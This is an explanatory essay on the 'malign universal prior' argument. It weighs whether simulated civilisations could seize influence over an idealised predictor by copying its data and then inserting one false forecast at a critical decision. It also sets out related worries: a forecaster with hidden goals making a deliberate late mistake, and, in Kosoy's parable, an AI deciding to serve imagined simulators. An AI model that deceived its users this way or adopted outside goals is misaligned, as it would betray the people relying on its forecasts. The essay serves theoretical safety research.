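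Another of his examples is set in our universe. Starting in 2100, a program prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron on and off the Moon on schedule could make this program print any message they liked. But the program would have very little weight, because it takes a great many bits to specify the Moon, iron and the year 2100 in terms of basic physics.

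The inhabitants should therefore look for short read-out rules. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life, it is simpler to pick out a cell that was alive at the start than some other cell, and simpler to print a cell's state than to reverse it first. A civilisation there might therefore try to control the region where its universe began.

Each extra bit halves a rule's weight, so a few rules can outweigh all the rest. Suppose the shortest rule the inhabitants can exploit takes 20 bits and ten others take 25 bits each. The shortest has 32 times the weight of each of the others, and 76% of the total. Xu concludes that a civilisation might get most of the available influence by controlling very small regions of space.

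The inhabitants can also use many channels at once. Christiano's suggestions include arranging star-sized clumps of matter to spell out the message, encoding it in the most energetic events in the universe, and building a quadrillion cameras that all record it. In a Game of Life universe, engineers could make a single cell's states spell out the message over consecutive time steps. A rule for reading that cell would be much shorter than one for reading a hard drive, because a drive's contents mean something only to people who know how the drive works.

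### Choosing what to write

The predictor discards a program as soon as its output differs from the predictor's data, so a civilisation that only broadcast its demands would have no influence. The civilisation has to copy the data accurately until an important decision comes up, and then output one false forecast. The next observation will rule out the program, but by then the predictor will have acted on the forecast.

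To copy the data, the inhabitants have to work out what data some predictor elsewhere is receiving. In Christiano's original proposal, they survey the universes they care about, looking for places where someone uses the prior for an important decision. They pick one at random, favouring those where the stakes are high and where the predictor's programming language makes the inhabitants' own universe short to describe. Then they write out the data they expect the predictor there to receive, which probably requires simulating its surroundings.

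Christiano later told this as a story about a civilisation whose physics fits in a 22-state Turing machine. It devotes a tiny fraction of its resources to the project, which still amounts to about a billion billion years of effort. Its historians study which civilisations use universal priors, how those civilisations define the priors, and how they connect them to sensors. Its engineers then write to every channel they can easily influence. The work continues indefinitely, although they never get feedback on whether it succeeds.

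### Cohen's objection

Cohen doubts that the inhabitants could aim their messages, because nothing they observe can reveal what their machine writes on its output tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally likely machine writes a 0.

Cohen's example is the ten-state machine described earlier. Even if its inhabitants know everything else about it, they face 3⁸⁰ equally likely read-out rules. Guessing the right one is about as likely as correctly calling 127 coin tosses in a row, and intelligence doesn't improve the odds. Their physicists might discover that state 7 organises most of what happens in their world, but it would be a mistake to infer from this what the machine prints in state 7. Cohen thinks building a beacon involves the same mistake, because what is conspicuous inside the universe need not have anything to do with the output.

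Their own existence gives the inhabitants one clue. If they think someone is running many machines and stops each one when its output no longer matches the data, they can infer that their own universe's output has matched so far. Cohen argues that this gives them two reasons against sending messages.

First, the output is unlikely to come from a simple, conspicuous spot, because a much simpler machine could then have produced the same data, and the predictor would favour that machine. The output probably depends on the most complicated features of the inhabitants' world, such as their society, which are hard to change.

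Second, if the output already matches the data, any interference could spoil the match, so inhabitants who want the simulation to continue should change nothing. Writing a false forecast at a critical moment would end their own world, and Cohen expects survival to have much broader support than ending the world on the off chance of influencing another one. If he had to try to influence simulators, he would try to make the world go the way he wanted them to think worlds go, for example by showing that virtue is rewarded. He thinks even this is unlikely to work.

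### Is a camera any easier to find?

Christiano agrees that the inhabitants can't discover the read-out rule, but replies that the honest explanation of the data needs an arbitrary read-out rule too. Suppose the predictor's data come from a camera. The honest program computes the predictor's universe and prints what this camera records. The laws of physics don't single out that camera, so the program needs a rule that finds a particular device on a particular planet. The chance that a rule reverses every bit halves the weight of both explanations, so it doesn't change their relative weight.

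Christiano also thinks the 3⁸⁰ rules are the wrong ones to count. Each says what to print when the machine is in a certain state, and none of them would read a camera, which would take a longer program with many more states. Most such programs print garbage, but a tiny fraction print something coherent. As an illustration, he supposes that 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of them read a given camera and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that controls those events would then have 2⁴⁰⁰ times the weight of the camera, even though its guess about the channel is almost certainly wrong. The civilisation is also trying to make its message easy to find, which the camera's builder was not.

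Christiano sees one advantage for the camera. It exists earlier in history, in a world with less going on, so a rule like "find some interesting structure and read from it" would find it more easily. He thinks this effect is small compared with the advantages of trying, but calls his conclusion tentative.

In response to the advice to change nothing, he says the inhabitants should target channels that haven't started printing yet, so that their universe has no record of successful predictions to protect. The honest program has no such record either, since it prints nothing until somebody builds the camera. And if the predictor is only reasoning about the inhabitants, nobody will switch them off. Cohen had anticipated part of this. He thinks most simple machines would start printing long before life evolved, because a rule that delayed printing until intelligent life appeared would need a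 cumbersome description of how to recognise it.

### Acting on a guess

Cohen replies that sensible agents don't act on guesses in the way the story requires. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.9, and another either always pays 1 or always pays nothing, with equal probability. A gambler with one play wouldn't toss a coin to decide which kind the second machine is and then act as if the coin were right. Trying out a guess can be worthwhile if you learn from the result, but the inhabitants never learn anything about the output. Cohen thinks the story overrides their good sense at every step, both when they decide to pursue the project and when they choose a channel. Each override may take only a few bits to specify, but by the end their intelligence explains little of what they do.

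Christiano replied that the inhabitants choose whatever policy gives them the most influence. They could guess at random, so they should do at least that well. He also explained why they don't need to know whether the machine reverses their bits. Suppose the predictor has seen 0110 and the inhabitants want it to expect a 1 next, so they write 01101. A machine that reverses every bit prints 10010, not 0110 followed by a 0, and the predictor has already ruled that machine out because its first digit is wrong.

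Cohen conceded that the inhabitants are not completely ignorant. The output is probably simple to describe in terms of their world, so if they write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, the output is slightly more likely to contain it. He still thought this gave them very limited and imprecise control.

Christiano has the stronger argument about knowledge, because the predictor's data rule out programs that the inhabitants can't rule out themselves. Suppose the programs containing the inhabitants have a total weight of 10³⁰ units, but those that print the inhabitants' message have only three. The honest camera program has one unit. Nearly everything else prints garbage, and the predictor has ruled it out by the time of the decision. The chance that any given one of these universes has the right channel is 3 in 10³⁰, but programs that print the message have three quarters of the *remaining*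 weight.

But this gives the inhabitants a reason to act only if they see themselves as choosing for all these programs at once, as an updateless agent would. A causal decision theorist considers only the effects of her own act in whichever program she is in. That act has a 3 in 10³⁰ chance of affecting the predictor, so she would sensibly spend her time on something else. Cohen's complaint about guessing is therefore reasonable for many ordinary agents, and Christiano's civilisation needs either an unusual decision theory or a predictor that simulates people making commitments.

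The inhabitants also have to copy the right data, which is a separate problem from finding the channel. If they divide their efforts equally among a million predictors, the three units in the example become three millionths for each, and the honest program wins easily. But if they start with an advantage of 2⁴⁰⁰, dividing it by a million hardly matters. Both sets of numbers are made up for illustration.

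Cohen has since concentrated on this second problem. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the inhabitants also have to locate the camera, so its awkward location gives them no advantage. A program could sample directly from whatever distribution of important worlds the inhabitants use, without simulating any inhabitants. Cohen and Hutter add that the inhabitants would have to be immune to concerns of "futility, unverifiability, and expense". Cohen and Hutter also report that Christiano once seemed to accept the point about location, but that they have struggled to get clarity on it in more recent conversations. The disagreement is now more about which explanation takes fewer bits than about what the inhabitants can know.

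### Channels that close before life appears

The inhabitants could not influence many of the simplest output channels. In the Game of Life, for example, a short rule would print one cell's state from the first time step onward, but intelligent life would appear only after the program had printed an enormous number of bits. In our universe, most of space is too far away for us ever to affect.

Xu answers that the honest program can't use those channels either. A program that forecasts what someone will type next also has to start reading at a particular late time. So the inhabitants' channel only has to be simple compared with the channels used by other programs that predict equally well.

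Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, still lists late times as an obstacle because specifying them may take too many bits. The number of bits depends on the time. An arbitrary 100-digit number takes about 330 bits to write down, but 10¹⁰⁰ takes very few, and inhabitants who can wait could prepare for a round number like that. A rule could also start reading when a short trigger pattern appears at a certain place. If the pattern never occurs naturally, the inhabitants can think for as long as they like before producing it themselves. These rules avoid much of the need for extra bits to specify a late time, but the inhabitants still have to guess the number or the trigger.

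Other channels may be too fast to control. If a rule prints a cell's state at every time step, the inhabitants can't simulate the predictor's world quickly enough to keep up. They could calculate the results beforehand and broadcast them later, but physics may not allow any machine to change a cell at will on every step. Xu expects them to settle for the simplest channel they can control.

### What it would cost

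The universal prior doesn't take into account how long a program runs, but computing time still matters to the inhabitants of a simulated universe. To influence predictions, they would have to simulate other universes, find the predictors and work out their data, perhaps in precise historical detail. They could instead use the same resources for things they value directly, such as running happy copies of themselves. Xu replies that they could influence a large number of universes, and that much of the work stays the same however many they influence. He adds that some universes will have far more computing power than others, and that their inhabitants could simulate the simpler universes with little of it.

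Christiano also suggests that a civilisation could reduce the resources it expects to spend by deciding by lottery whether to go ahead. If it goes ahead with a probability of 1%, its weight falls by a factor of 100, or just under seven bits. Cohen objects that this reduces the expected benefit by the same factor as the expected spending. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes gains nothing from a 1% chance of buying them at that price, because they will get the shoes only one time in a hundred.

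The comparison with shoes fails if the inhabitants start with a large advantage. Suppose their programs have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, which gives them 99.9% of the total. If they act with a probability of 1%, the ratio drops to 10 to 1, and they still hold 91% while using a hundredth of the resources on average. Cohen is right if the two sides start out equal, because acting with a probability of 1% then reduces the inhabitants' share from 50% to 1%.

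In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) asks whether the inhabitants could do this calculation. They want to find a predictor that uses something like the universal prior, so they simulate its universe. Inside that simulation, the predictor runs many programs, one of which computes the inhabitants' own universe. This inner copy runs much more slowly than the original, because most of the computation goes to simulating irrelevant stars and running other programs. By the time the inhabitants see the predictor read their channel, their chance to write to it may be far in the past.

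The inhabitants might get around this by reasoning ahead of the simulation. As nostalgebraist concedes, they could guess that a predictor will keep using the same channel, but it would be much harder to guess which forecasts they should want it to make in a future they haven't simulated. The problem seems less serious if the predictor consults the prior only once, because its earlier data then don't depend on the prior, and the inhabitants can reproduce them without simulating the predictor's calculation. A predictor that has relied on the prior for years is harder to imitate, because its past forecasts have affected what it now observes.

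Steering is also difficult because practical predictors would use a computable substitute for the universal prior, preferably a fast one. Such a substitute would probably penalise slow programs, and a universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes is a very slow program. nostalgebraist therefore argues that inhabitants cannot influence the practical substitutes they are able to calculate, only the universal prior, which they cannot calculate.

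One reply to nostalgebraist compares the inhabitants to an expert on a panel of ten advisers, who can think of ways to win over the government without creating clones of it and all ten experts. Some chess programs also play well with a rough model, in which both sides move at random beyond a certain depth. These examples show that an agent can sometimes influence a process that it can't reproduce. But nostalgebraist worries that small errors could grow from one level of simulation to the next, and nobody in the discussion had a formal model that would settle this.

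Inhabitants who could foresee their own message might also decide to write something different, which would make the forecast wrong. Mathematicians can avoid this paradox with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that gives probabilities consistent with how everyone will respond to them. One participant suspected that the only consistent message would then be random noise. Another pointed out that if only two of 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions were consistent, the oracle would narrow the possibilities by 99 bits. Who is right depends on whether the inhabitants want to contradict the forecast or agree with it.

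### Rivals who want the opposite

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, some will want a 1 where others want a 0, and their efforts may cancel out. Each can foresee this, so it may not bother to try.

Xu gives two reasons why cancellation might not occur. A civilisation's weight falls exponentially with the complexity of its universe, so one simple universe may outweigh all its rivals. Civilisations also have different values, so few may care about any given decision. Even if civilisations in 100 equally influential universes want different things, each could act with 1% probability and get a hundredth of the resources on average. If they draw independently, though, exactly one acts only 37% of the time, none acts another 37% of the time, and at least two get in each other's way the remaining 26%. They would do better to agree in advance on who gets which decisions.

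Christiano expects these civilisations to reach such agreements early in their histories, to avoid wasting resources on competition, though he says his confidence in bargaining between universes is a minority view. Wyeth is more doubtful, because the civilisations can't communicate and may find it hard to reason about one another, since none of them can compute the universal prior.

Even if rival civilisations' manipulations cancelled out, they would still make the predictor less accurate. Suppose 45% of the remaining weight belongs to civilisations that write a 1, 45% to civilisations that write a 0, and 10% to an honest program that correctly forecasts a 1. The predictor gives a 1 a 55% chance, whereas the honest program alone would have made it certain. Christiano uses a similar point to argue that competition can't keep the prior free of manipulation. While few civilisations interfere,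 each newcomer has a lot to gain by starting. Competition removes that incentive only once manipulators hold most of the weight.

All of this assumes that some civilisation wants to influence other universes, which Christiano names as his main uncertainty. Wyeth suspects that caring so much about universes one can't causally affect may be a philosophical mistake. The plan looks self-defeating to nostalgebraist, because the inhabitants are also trying to work out which program they are in, and writing false forecasts uses up resources to make reality more confusing for beings like themselves. Xu responds to doubts about motive by arguing that most civilisations can be uninterested as long as one sufficiently simple universe contains people who want to try.

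## Would an ideal predictor give such inhabitants any weight?

The inhabitants of a simple universe can steer a predictor only if the universal prior gives their program a large share of the weight. The main competing program computes the predictor's own universe and outputs what the predictor's camera records. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the split between the two depends on which is shorter and by how much.

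The inhabitants' program can get more weight than the honest program because the universal prior favors shorter programs, regardless of how much computation they do. The inhabitants' program has to compute a different universe in which people evolve and then simulate the predictor's world, but it can still be the shorter of the two.

### How a detour can be shorter

Xu illustrates this in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with an invented programming language, python^10. It is Python, except that programmers must type every letter and digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" then takes 67 characters, 50 of them for the word "print". But Python's exec command runs any program placed in quotation marks after it, so programmers can use 40 characters to type "exec" and then write the rest in normal Python, for a total of 66. For a program that has 1,000 letters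 and digits outside quotation marks in normal Python, this shortens the code by nearly 9,000 characters.

Nearly all of the shortest python^10 programs would therefore run ordinary Python inside them. If python^10 had a security feature that Python lacks, those programs wouldn't benefit from it. Xu thinks the shortest program for some data could similarly work by simulating a universe whose inhabitants have their own aims.

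Suppose a predictor must forecast what someone will type next. It could use a program that simulates that person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from the beginning of time. The program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. The universe's starting state may be much simpler than the present state of one room, so a program that simulates the whole universe could be shorter, though it would need extra bits to locate the typist.

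| Bits needed for | The person's surroundings | Our whole universe | Another universe that simulates ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 5,000 | 500 | 550 |
| Finding the output | 50 | 400 | 280 |
| The inhabitants' choice of this typist among a million targets | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 5,050 | 900 | 850 |

The other universe has more complicated laws here, but its inhabitants have put their copy of the typing somewhere easy to find. Their program is 50 bits shorter than the one that locates the original typing, so it has about 10¹⁵ times the weight.

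One objection is that a program whose output is true for a long time and then false must be longer than one whose output is always true, because it has to specify when to switch. Xu replies that the program specifies only laws, a starting state and a read-out rule, and that the people who evolve under those laws work out for themselves when to lie.

### Xu's estimates

Xu estimates how short such a program could be. Conway's Game of Life takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. He uses the smallest figure because the inhabitants can concentrate on predictors whose language allows a short program for their universe. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells and 2 bytes for a read-out rule, for a total of 16 bytes. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range for a universe with agents in it.

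These are guesses, and the one about the starting pattern is the most doubtful. Xu's reference points are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game. Neither is close to intelligent life, and nobody has found a pattern of any size that leads to it.

He then points out that the predictor's data include the fact that someone is using the universal prior, in a particular programming language, for an important decision. Most programs don't compute universes, many universes have no observers, and few observers would make such a decision. Xu guesses that the data contain at least a megabyte of information. Any program that fits them would be about that long, and describing a universe with agents would take at most a thousandth of that length. The rest could describe a universe whose inhabitants are likely to care about this decision.

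This comparison overstates the inhabitants' position, because the relative weight of two programs depends on the difference between their lengths, not their ratio. If one program takes a million bytes and its rival takes 1,000 more, the rival is only 0.1% longer, but its weight is smaller by a factor of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰. Specifying the inhabitants' universe adds length to their program, so it has to shorten the description of the data by at least as much. If Xu's megabyte figure is about right, there is a lot of length to save, but that doesn't show that the inhabitants' program saves more than the honest one.

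One possible advantage is the *anthropic update*, the accuracy that inhabitants gain by concentrating on predictors that already favour their universe and face important decisions. No method of prediction beats the universal prior on every possible string of data, so inhabitants who do better on some data must do worse on other data. This doesn't hurt them if they don't care about the other data. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given group of inhabitants. By ignoring the rest, the inhabitants can give each suitable universe a million to a billion times as much of their predictive power. He multiplies this by 1,000 because he guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important.

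In bits, these factors are less impressive. A factor of a million is worth about 20 bits, a billion about 30, and a thousand about 10, so the total saving is 30 to 40 bits. Forty bits is five bytes, less than a third of the 16 bytes in Xu's Game of Life example. The update could therefore decide a close contest, but it could not pay for a whole universe. (The honest program has to describe a universe too, so the inhabitants don't start 16 bytes behind.)

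The honest program could make the same saving if it had a short rule for finding important decisions that someone makes with the universal prior. Such a rule would have to define importance in terms of physics, whereas the inhabitants can recognise an important decision without a definition.

A predictor might try to remove this advantage by basing its choice of programming language on precise details of its history. The inhabitants would then have to simulate that history exactly to find out whether the language suits them. Xu notes that such a simulation might be easy in some universes, and that civilisations might avoid the problem by coordinating with one another.

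A later reviewer of Xu's post complained that the argument leaves out the most important counts. We would need to know how many programs up to a given length produce universes with such inhabitants, and how many predictors those inhabitants would have to divide their attention among. Nobody has estimated either number.

### A real planet and its copies

Dai made a more careful comparison, which Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. Suppose the predictor's planet and the simulators' civilisation are in universes with the same laws but different starting states. Writing K for description length, the shortest programs for the real planet and for one simulation of it have these lengths:

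real planet: K(laws) + K(real universe's starting state, given the laws) + K(address of the planet)

simulated planet: K(laws) + K(simulators' starting state, given the laws) + K(address of the simulation)

The laws take the same number of bits to describe in both cases, and there is no obvious reason why one starting state should take many more than the other. The program doesn't have to describe the simulators or their machines, because both arise from the starting state. Dai concludes that one simulation should have roughly the same weight as the real planet. He imagines simulators who have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations, each a full physical reconstruction with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. Together, the simulations would greatly outweigh the real planet. This assumes that civilisations fairly often go on to run such simulations, but even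 if only one in a million did, a trillion simulations each would still give odds of a million to one in favour of being in a simulation.

The number of simulations may matter less than this suggests. As a commenter on Wyeth's post points out, a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations doesn't get a trillion times the weight of one that runs a single simulation. Specifying one of a trillion simulations takes about 40 extra bits, which cuts each one's weight by a factor of about a trillion. The real planet's weight is also reduced, since picking it out from 10²⁴ planets would take about 80 bits. The result therefore depends on how many bits it takes to locate the simulations compared with the planet, which the simulators can influence by choosing where to put them.

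Dai argues that the simulations need not lose weight as time passes and nothing strange happens, because simulators can stop a simulation some time after interfering with it and use the computer for a new one that starts from an untouched copy. But Wyeth points out that a complete hypothesis also has to specify when the interference happens, and moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. Only about a million of the first billion seconds of a predictor's life can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. The predictor should eventually conclude that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth adds that description lengths grow very slowly, so the suspicion that it is in one could influence the predictor for many years, especially around important moments.

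### What changed Wyeth's mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument because the simulators' program also has to specify the predictor's planet, so the extra universe seemed to offer no advantage. He also thought that if the universal prior gives simulators significant weight, we should too, so they wouldn't be exploiting a mistake. He changed his mind after talking with several researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, who explained the argument slightly differently.

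Wyeth realized that the universal prior includes no assumption that anyone is computing it. We know that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe, perhaps in a brain or a robot. But the prior gives data that reach a thinking being no more weight than data recording conditions inside a star or a random cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a predictor's sensors. Simulators are interested only in decision makers, so their program doesn't need most of those bits.

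Which program is shorter then depends on whether it takes more bits to describe the simulators' physics or to single out a decision maker directly. Wyeth isn't sure, but he doubts that singling one out can take many more bits. Intelligent life fills the simulators' universe, so their physics would provide a fairly short description of intelligence, and the honest program could use that description too. On this reasoning, the two programs may be close in length, and the simulators would then lack the overwhelming advantage that some versions of the argument give them.

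Wyeth also lists conditions that have to hold before the simulators get any influence. The previous section covered his doubts about late times, rival civilisations and caring about universes one can't affect. His other conditions are these:

- The simulators' universe must be simple to compute.
- It must produce intelligent life through its laws. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, pointing at the predictor would be shorter.
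- The simulators must have enough computing power for the simulations.
- The predictor's universe must be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators will need far more simulations to include it.
- The predictor must be able to reason about the simulators, at least approximately.

He now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the universal prior isn't dangerous in practice. He compares the argument to one that might persuade someone who believes their mind is separate from the physical world. Such a person might find it surprising to be a conscious being instead of a rock, and conclude that a conscious creator must have wanted them to exist.

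### Does enough data remove the influence?

John Wentworth, another researcher who works on the theory of agents, objects in a review under Xu's post that the universal prior comes with a guarantee of accuracy. Suppose the honest program is ℓ bits long and correctly predicts everything the predictor will ever see. Then the prior always gives the true data a weight of at least 2^−ℓ, however long the data become. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the predictor gave to what actually happened at each step,

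p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≥ 2^−ℓ.

Giving the truth a probability of one in 1,000 uses up about 10 bits of this allowance. If the honest program is 900 bits long, the predictor can make such a mistake at most about 90 times. Leike and Hutter describe a closely related limit on wrong predictions. Wentworth concludes that inhabitants can have no lasting influence, because every false forecast reduces their weight. He argues that the problem must therefore go away if the predictor takes in enough data before anyone relies on it, but adds that nobody can calculate how much is enough.

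Christiano replied that some important decisions get no feedback. Inhabitants who can recognise these decisions can lie about them and tell the truth about everything else. The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur, and inhabitants lose no weight for lies the predictor can't check.

Wentworth answered that feedback matters because it provides information, which people can supply in advance. If they can tell which answer is right in every class of cases that the inhabitants could recognise, they can include such cases in the predictor's data before relying on it. Christiano pointed out that they would also have to know which cases to include. If they missed a class of cases where mistakes are catastrophic, they would find out only when the first catastrophe happened. Christiano seems right that the guarantee is too weak for such decisions, since it would allow about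 90 of them to go wrong.

The guarantee also has a gap, which Wentworth himself points out. It applies only to data from a computable process, but the universal prior isn't computable, so a world that depends on the predictor's forecasts isn't computable either. For example, someone could run a second copy of the predictor, see what the original was about to forecast, and make the opposite happen every time. Wentworth suspects that inhabitants are a problem only in such worlds. Theorists already know that predictors need better ways to reason about worlds that contain the predictors themselves, and he expects the inhabitants' influence to disappear once theorists find them.

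Christiano doubts this, since replacing the prior with a reflective oracle, which handles such loops consistently, seems to leave the same problem. But he agrees that the inhabitants are unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor that finds and runs a program much smarter than itself could have used the same computing power to be smarter. Kosoy disagrees, because the predictor can infer what the inhabitants would do by reasoning about them in general terms, without running their program, and this might take very little computing power.

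### A prior that nobody can compute

The weights and guarantees discussed so far apply to an ideal predictor, which could not exist in a computable universe. As nostalgebraist objected, the inhabitants can only study predictors that use a computable substitute for the ideal prior, and influencing the ideal prior does not necessarily influence the substitute.

One reply is that theorists often study an ideal case and then correct for how real cases differ. Nobody can calculate the prior exactly, but people can reason about it approximately, as Christiano and his critics do, and the inhabitants could do the same. A theorist could also replace the universal prior with one over a finite set of programs that all stop. That prior would be computable, and some of its programs could still contain universes with clever inhabitants.

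nostalgebraist accepts that idealisations are often useful but doubts that this one is. An engineer who treats air as having no viscosity at all will be right about most of the air around a wing and badly wrong about the forces on it, because they depend on a thin layer of slow air at the wing's surface. Ignoring a small effect can change the whole result. This is why he worries about small errors that grow from one level of simulation to the next. His main critic agreed that the argument would fail if small approximations had such large effects, but thought that they probably don't.

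The objection therefore shows only that conclusions about the ideal prior don't automatically apply to real predictors. The inhabitants still have some weight in the ideal prior because their program exists and is short.

Xu suggests another way the influence might disappear. If everyone who thinks carefully about the universal prior decides not to trust it, nobody will use it for important decisions, and inhabitants will have no reason to manipulate it. This argument fails if some universes contain people who don't notice the problem. In a universe with enormous computing power, for instance, someone might invent the prior and immediately start making decisions with a close approximation of it.

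### Penalties for slow programs

A predictor could give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. The speed prior, which Xu discusses, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps then has a weight of

2^−(ℓ + log₂ t) = 2^−ℓ / t.

A penalty on running time counts against the inhabitants, because their program has to run for a very long time before it predicts anything useful. But the penalty grows slowly. A program that takes ten billion times as long as its rival loses only 33 bits. The honest program is also very slow if it computes a whole universe to predict one camera. The penalty most favors programs that don't compute universes at all, such as a rough set of rules about what people tend to type.

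Xu also reports an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that even fast programs could contain something that wastes time on its own aims. Suppose a fast program sorts pictures by first searching for a neural network that can do it and then using that network. Searching for a fast network might take more time than it saves, so the fastest program overall might use a slow one. The slow network could then use the time it doesn't need for sorting to manipulate the predictor.

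A stricter alternative came up in the comments on Wyeth's post. The predictor considers only programs up to a certain length and stops any that exceed a time limit. This cut-off induction is computable, though it requires an extreme amount of computation, and it has a similar guarantee. Its total extra error compared with any efficient program within the limits is at most that program's description length.

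Another commenter objected that a time limit would usually rule out our universe because it takes so long to compute. The remaining programs would be forecasting methods instead of descriptions of the world. One of them might be a compact forecaster with goals of its own, which could predict well for years and then make one deliberate mistake. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the total error. The commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining why error bounds would rule out such a program. The defender of cut-off induction replied that scientists also use approximations and that he only wanted a predictor that works well. That aim is reasonable for ordinary forecasts, but it doesn't address the worry about a single forecast on which everything depends.

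### The Holy One

Xu partly attributes the problem to the universal prior's strange idea of simplicity, which ignores running time. Kosoy thinks the problem is more general and illustrates it with a parable in her review of Xu's post.

You wake up with no memories, in a chalk circle surrounded by seven wizards. They call you the Holy One and say they spent thirty years on a spell to summon you, because creatures from the Abyss are about to break into their world. You find that you want to help whoever summoned you. You are far more intelligent than the wizards and soon understand their world well enough to save it. But you wonder why you are the Holy One and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid in a nearby village, or a clump of water in the sea.

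You want a theory that explains exactly what you observe, which depends on who you are as well as on the laws of nature. So you invent *metacosmology*, the study of which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life, and of what minds and civilisations arise in them. You can't predict any of these universes in detail, but you can estimate what is common among them. You discover that many contain civilisations that would want to simulate your world from the Holy One's point of view, and would store the simulation somewhere easy to describe. This explains very well why you are the Holy One, though it explains the world's laws no better than before. You conclude that the simulators are the ones who really summoned you, and you set out to do what they want.

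Kosoy's story requires a reasoner that prefers simple explanations, is intelligent enough to do metacosmology, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. She calls a reasoner with such hypotheses *cartesian* because it treats itself as separate from the world. The story doesn't depend on ignoring running time, so she expects a speed prior to have the same weakness. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, also argues that the universal prior isn't essential to Christiano's argument.

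A cartesian reasoner can't accept the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis, because physics describes particles and fields, not what a particular camera will show. The hypothesis also needs what Kosoy calls *bridge rules*, which translate the physical description into what the camera shows. In UDASSA's terms, bridge rules are part of the location cost. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that bridge rules for a camera are extremely complicated, and that simulators can provide simpler ones by writing the same data into something like the spins of electrons. If this saves 100 bits, the simulation becomes 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times more likely relative to the ordinary explanation, so the simulators can change what the reasoner expects.

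Kosoy gives a more ordinary example of what goes wrong when hypotheses are about one's own observations. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI might hypothesize that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant changes. A physicist would dismiss this, because describing that particular camera and towel in the language of physics would take an enormous number of bits. But a cartesian reasoner can describe the same event very briefly as "all my pixels are black", so the hypothesis is barely longer than normal physics alone.

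*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a similar diagnosis of AI systems trained to predict data, locating the problem in how a system models its "cameras", the sources of its data. A system that is very uncertain about how its cameras work may consider the possibility that they are simulated. If it searches very generally for explanations, it would come across this possibility even though considering it doesn't help predict the training data.

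One reader doubted that a sensible reasoner would ever be very confident of a metacosmological argument. He asked whether Kosoy herself would come to believe the simulators' story if she studied metacosmology long enough, and if not, why a smart machine would. Kosoy answered that people aren't persuaded because they don't know any metacosmology. She also thinks the story's plausibility depends on who hears it. A milkmaid has much less reason than the Holy One to think simulators would single her out. So two people could know the same facts about the world and still disagree about whether it is simulated, because each is trying to explain a different point of view.

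### Looking for oneself in the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* to avoid bridge rules. "Physicalism" here means that a hypothesis describes the whole world from nobody's point of view. The agent knows its own program and searches the hypothetical world for places where that program is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the program receives there. If the program isn't running anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis. Hypotheses don't need a rule identifying which camera is the agent's, so simulators can't gain an advantage by offering a shorter one.

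"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles worlds too complicated for the agent to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian assigns one probability to every event. An infra-Bayesian can use a set of probability distributions and choose the action whose worst expected result over that set is best. Suppose someone has the right theory about every second bit of a sequence and no idea about the rest. An ordinary Bayesian who guesses wrong about the rest may never settle on the right theory, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave those bits open. Leaving parts of the world open is useful for a predictor that is itself part of the world it predicts, since it can't have a complete model of that world.

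Kosoy says physicalism takes away the astronomical advantage of the simulators' hypotheses but doesn't eliminate them. A predictor could then use a safeguard such as acting only when every hypothesis with enough weight agrees. Christiano was less optimistic. He argued that a confidence threshold no longer helps once the simulators' hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the true hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of theirs. He didn't think removing bridge rules would achieve this by itself, because the simulators would still gain from concentrating on influential decisions.

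Kosoy argued that once the bridge rules are gone, only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and the true hypothesis explains those as well as the simulators' hypotheses do. She made an exception for real evidence of simulators, such as a physical constant with exactly the value they like, and thinks it would then be rational to take them into account. This is a good answer to the part of the argument that relies on the bits needed to specify a location, but it doesn't show how many bits the simulators would still save elsewhere.

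Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree with one another, though she had not proved this when she spoke to Filan. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree, but cartesian agents don't really share a prior, because each one's hypotheses are about its own observations. If the conjecture is true, a machine and its user would come to agree about whether they were simulated, as long as both were physicalist agents.

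She added that some cartesian agents might discover physicalism on their own, as one hypothesis among many. This might protect them from simulators, but it could also create a new danger, because the hypothesis would itself have to behave like a physicalist agent, whose goals might differ from those of the predictor that contains it.

### Predictors inside their own hypotheses

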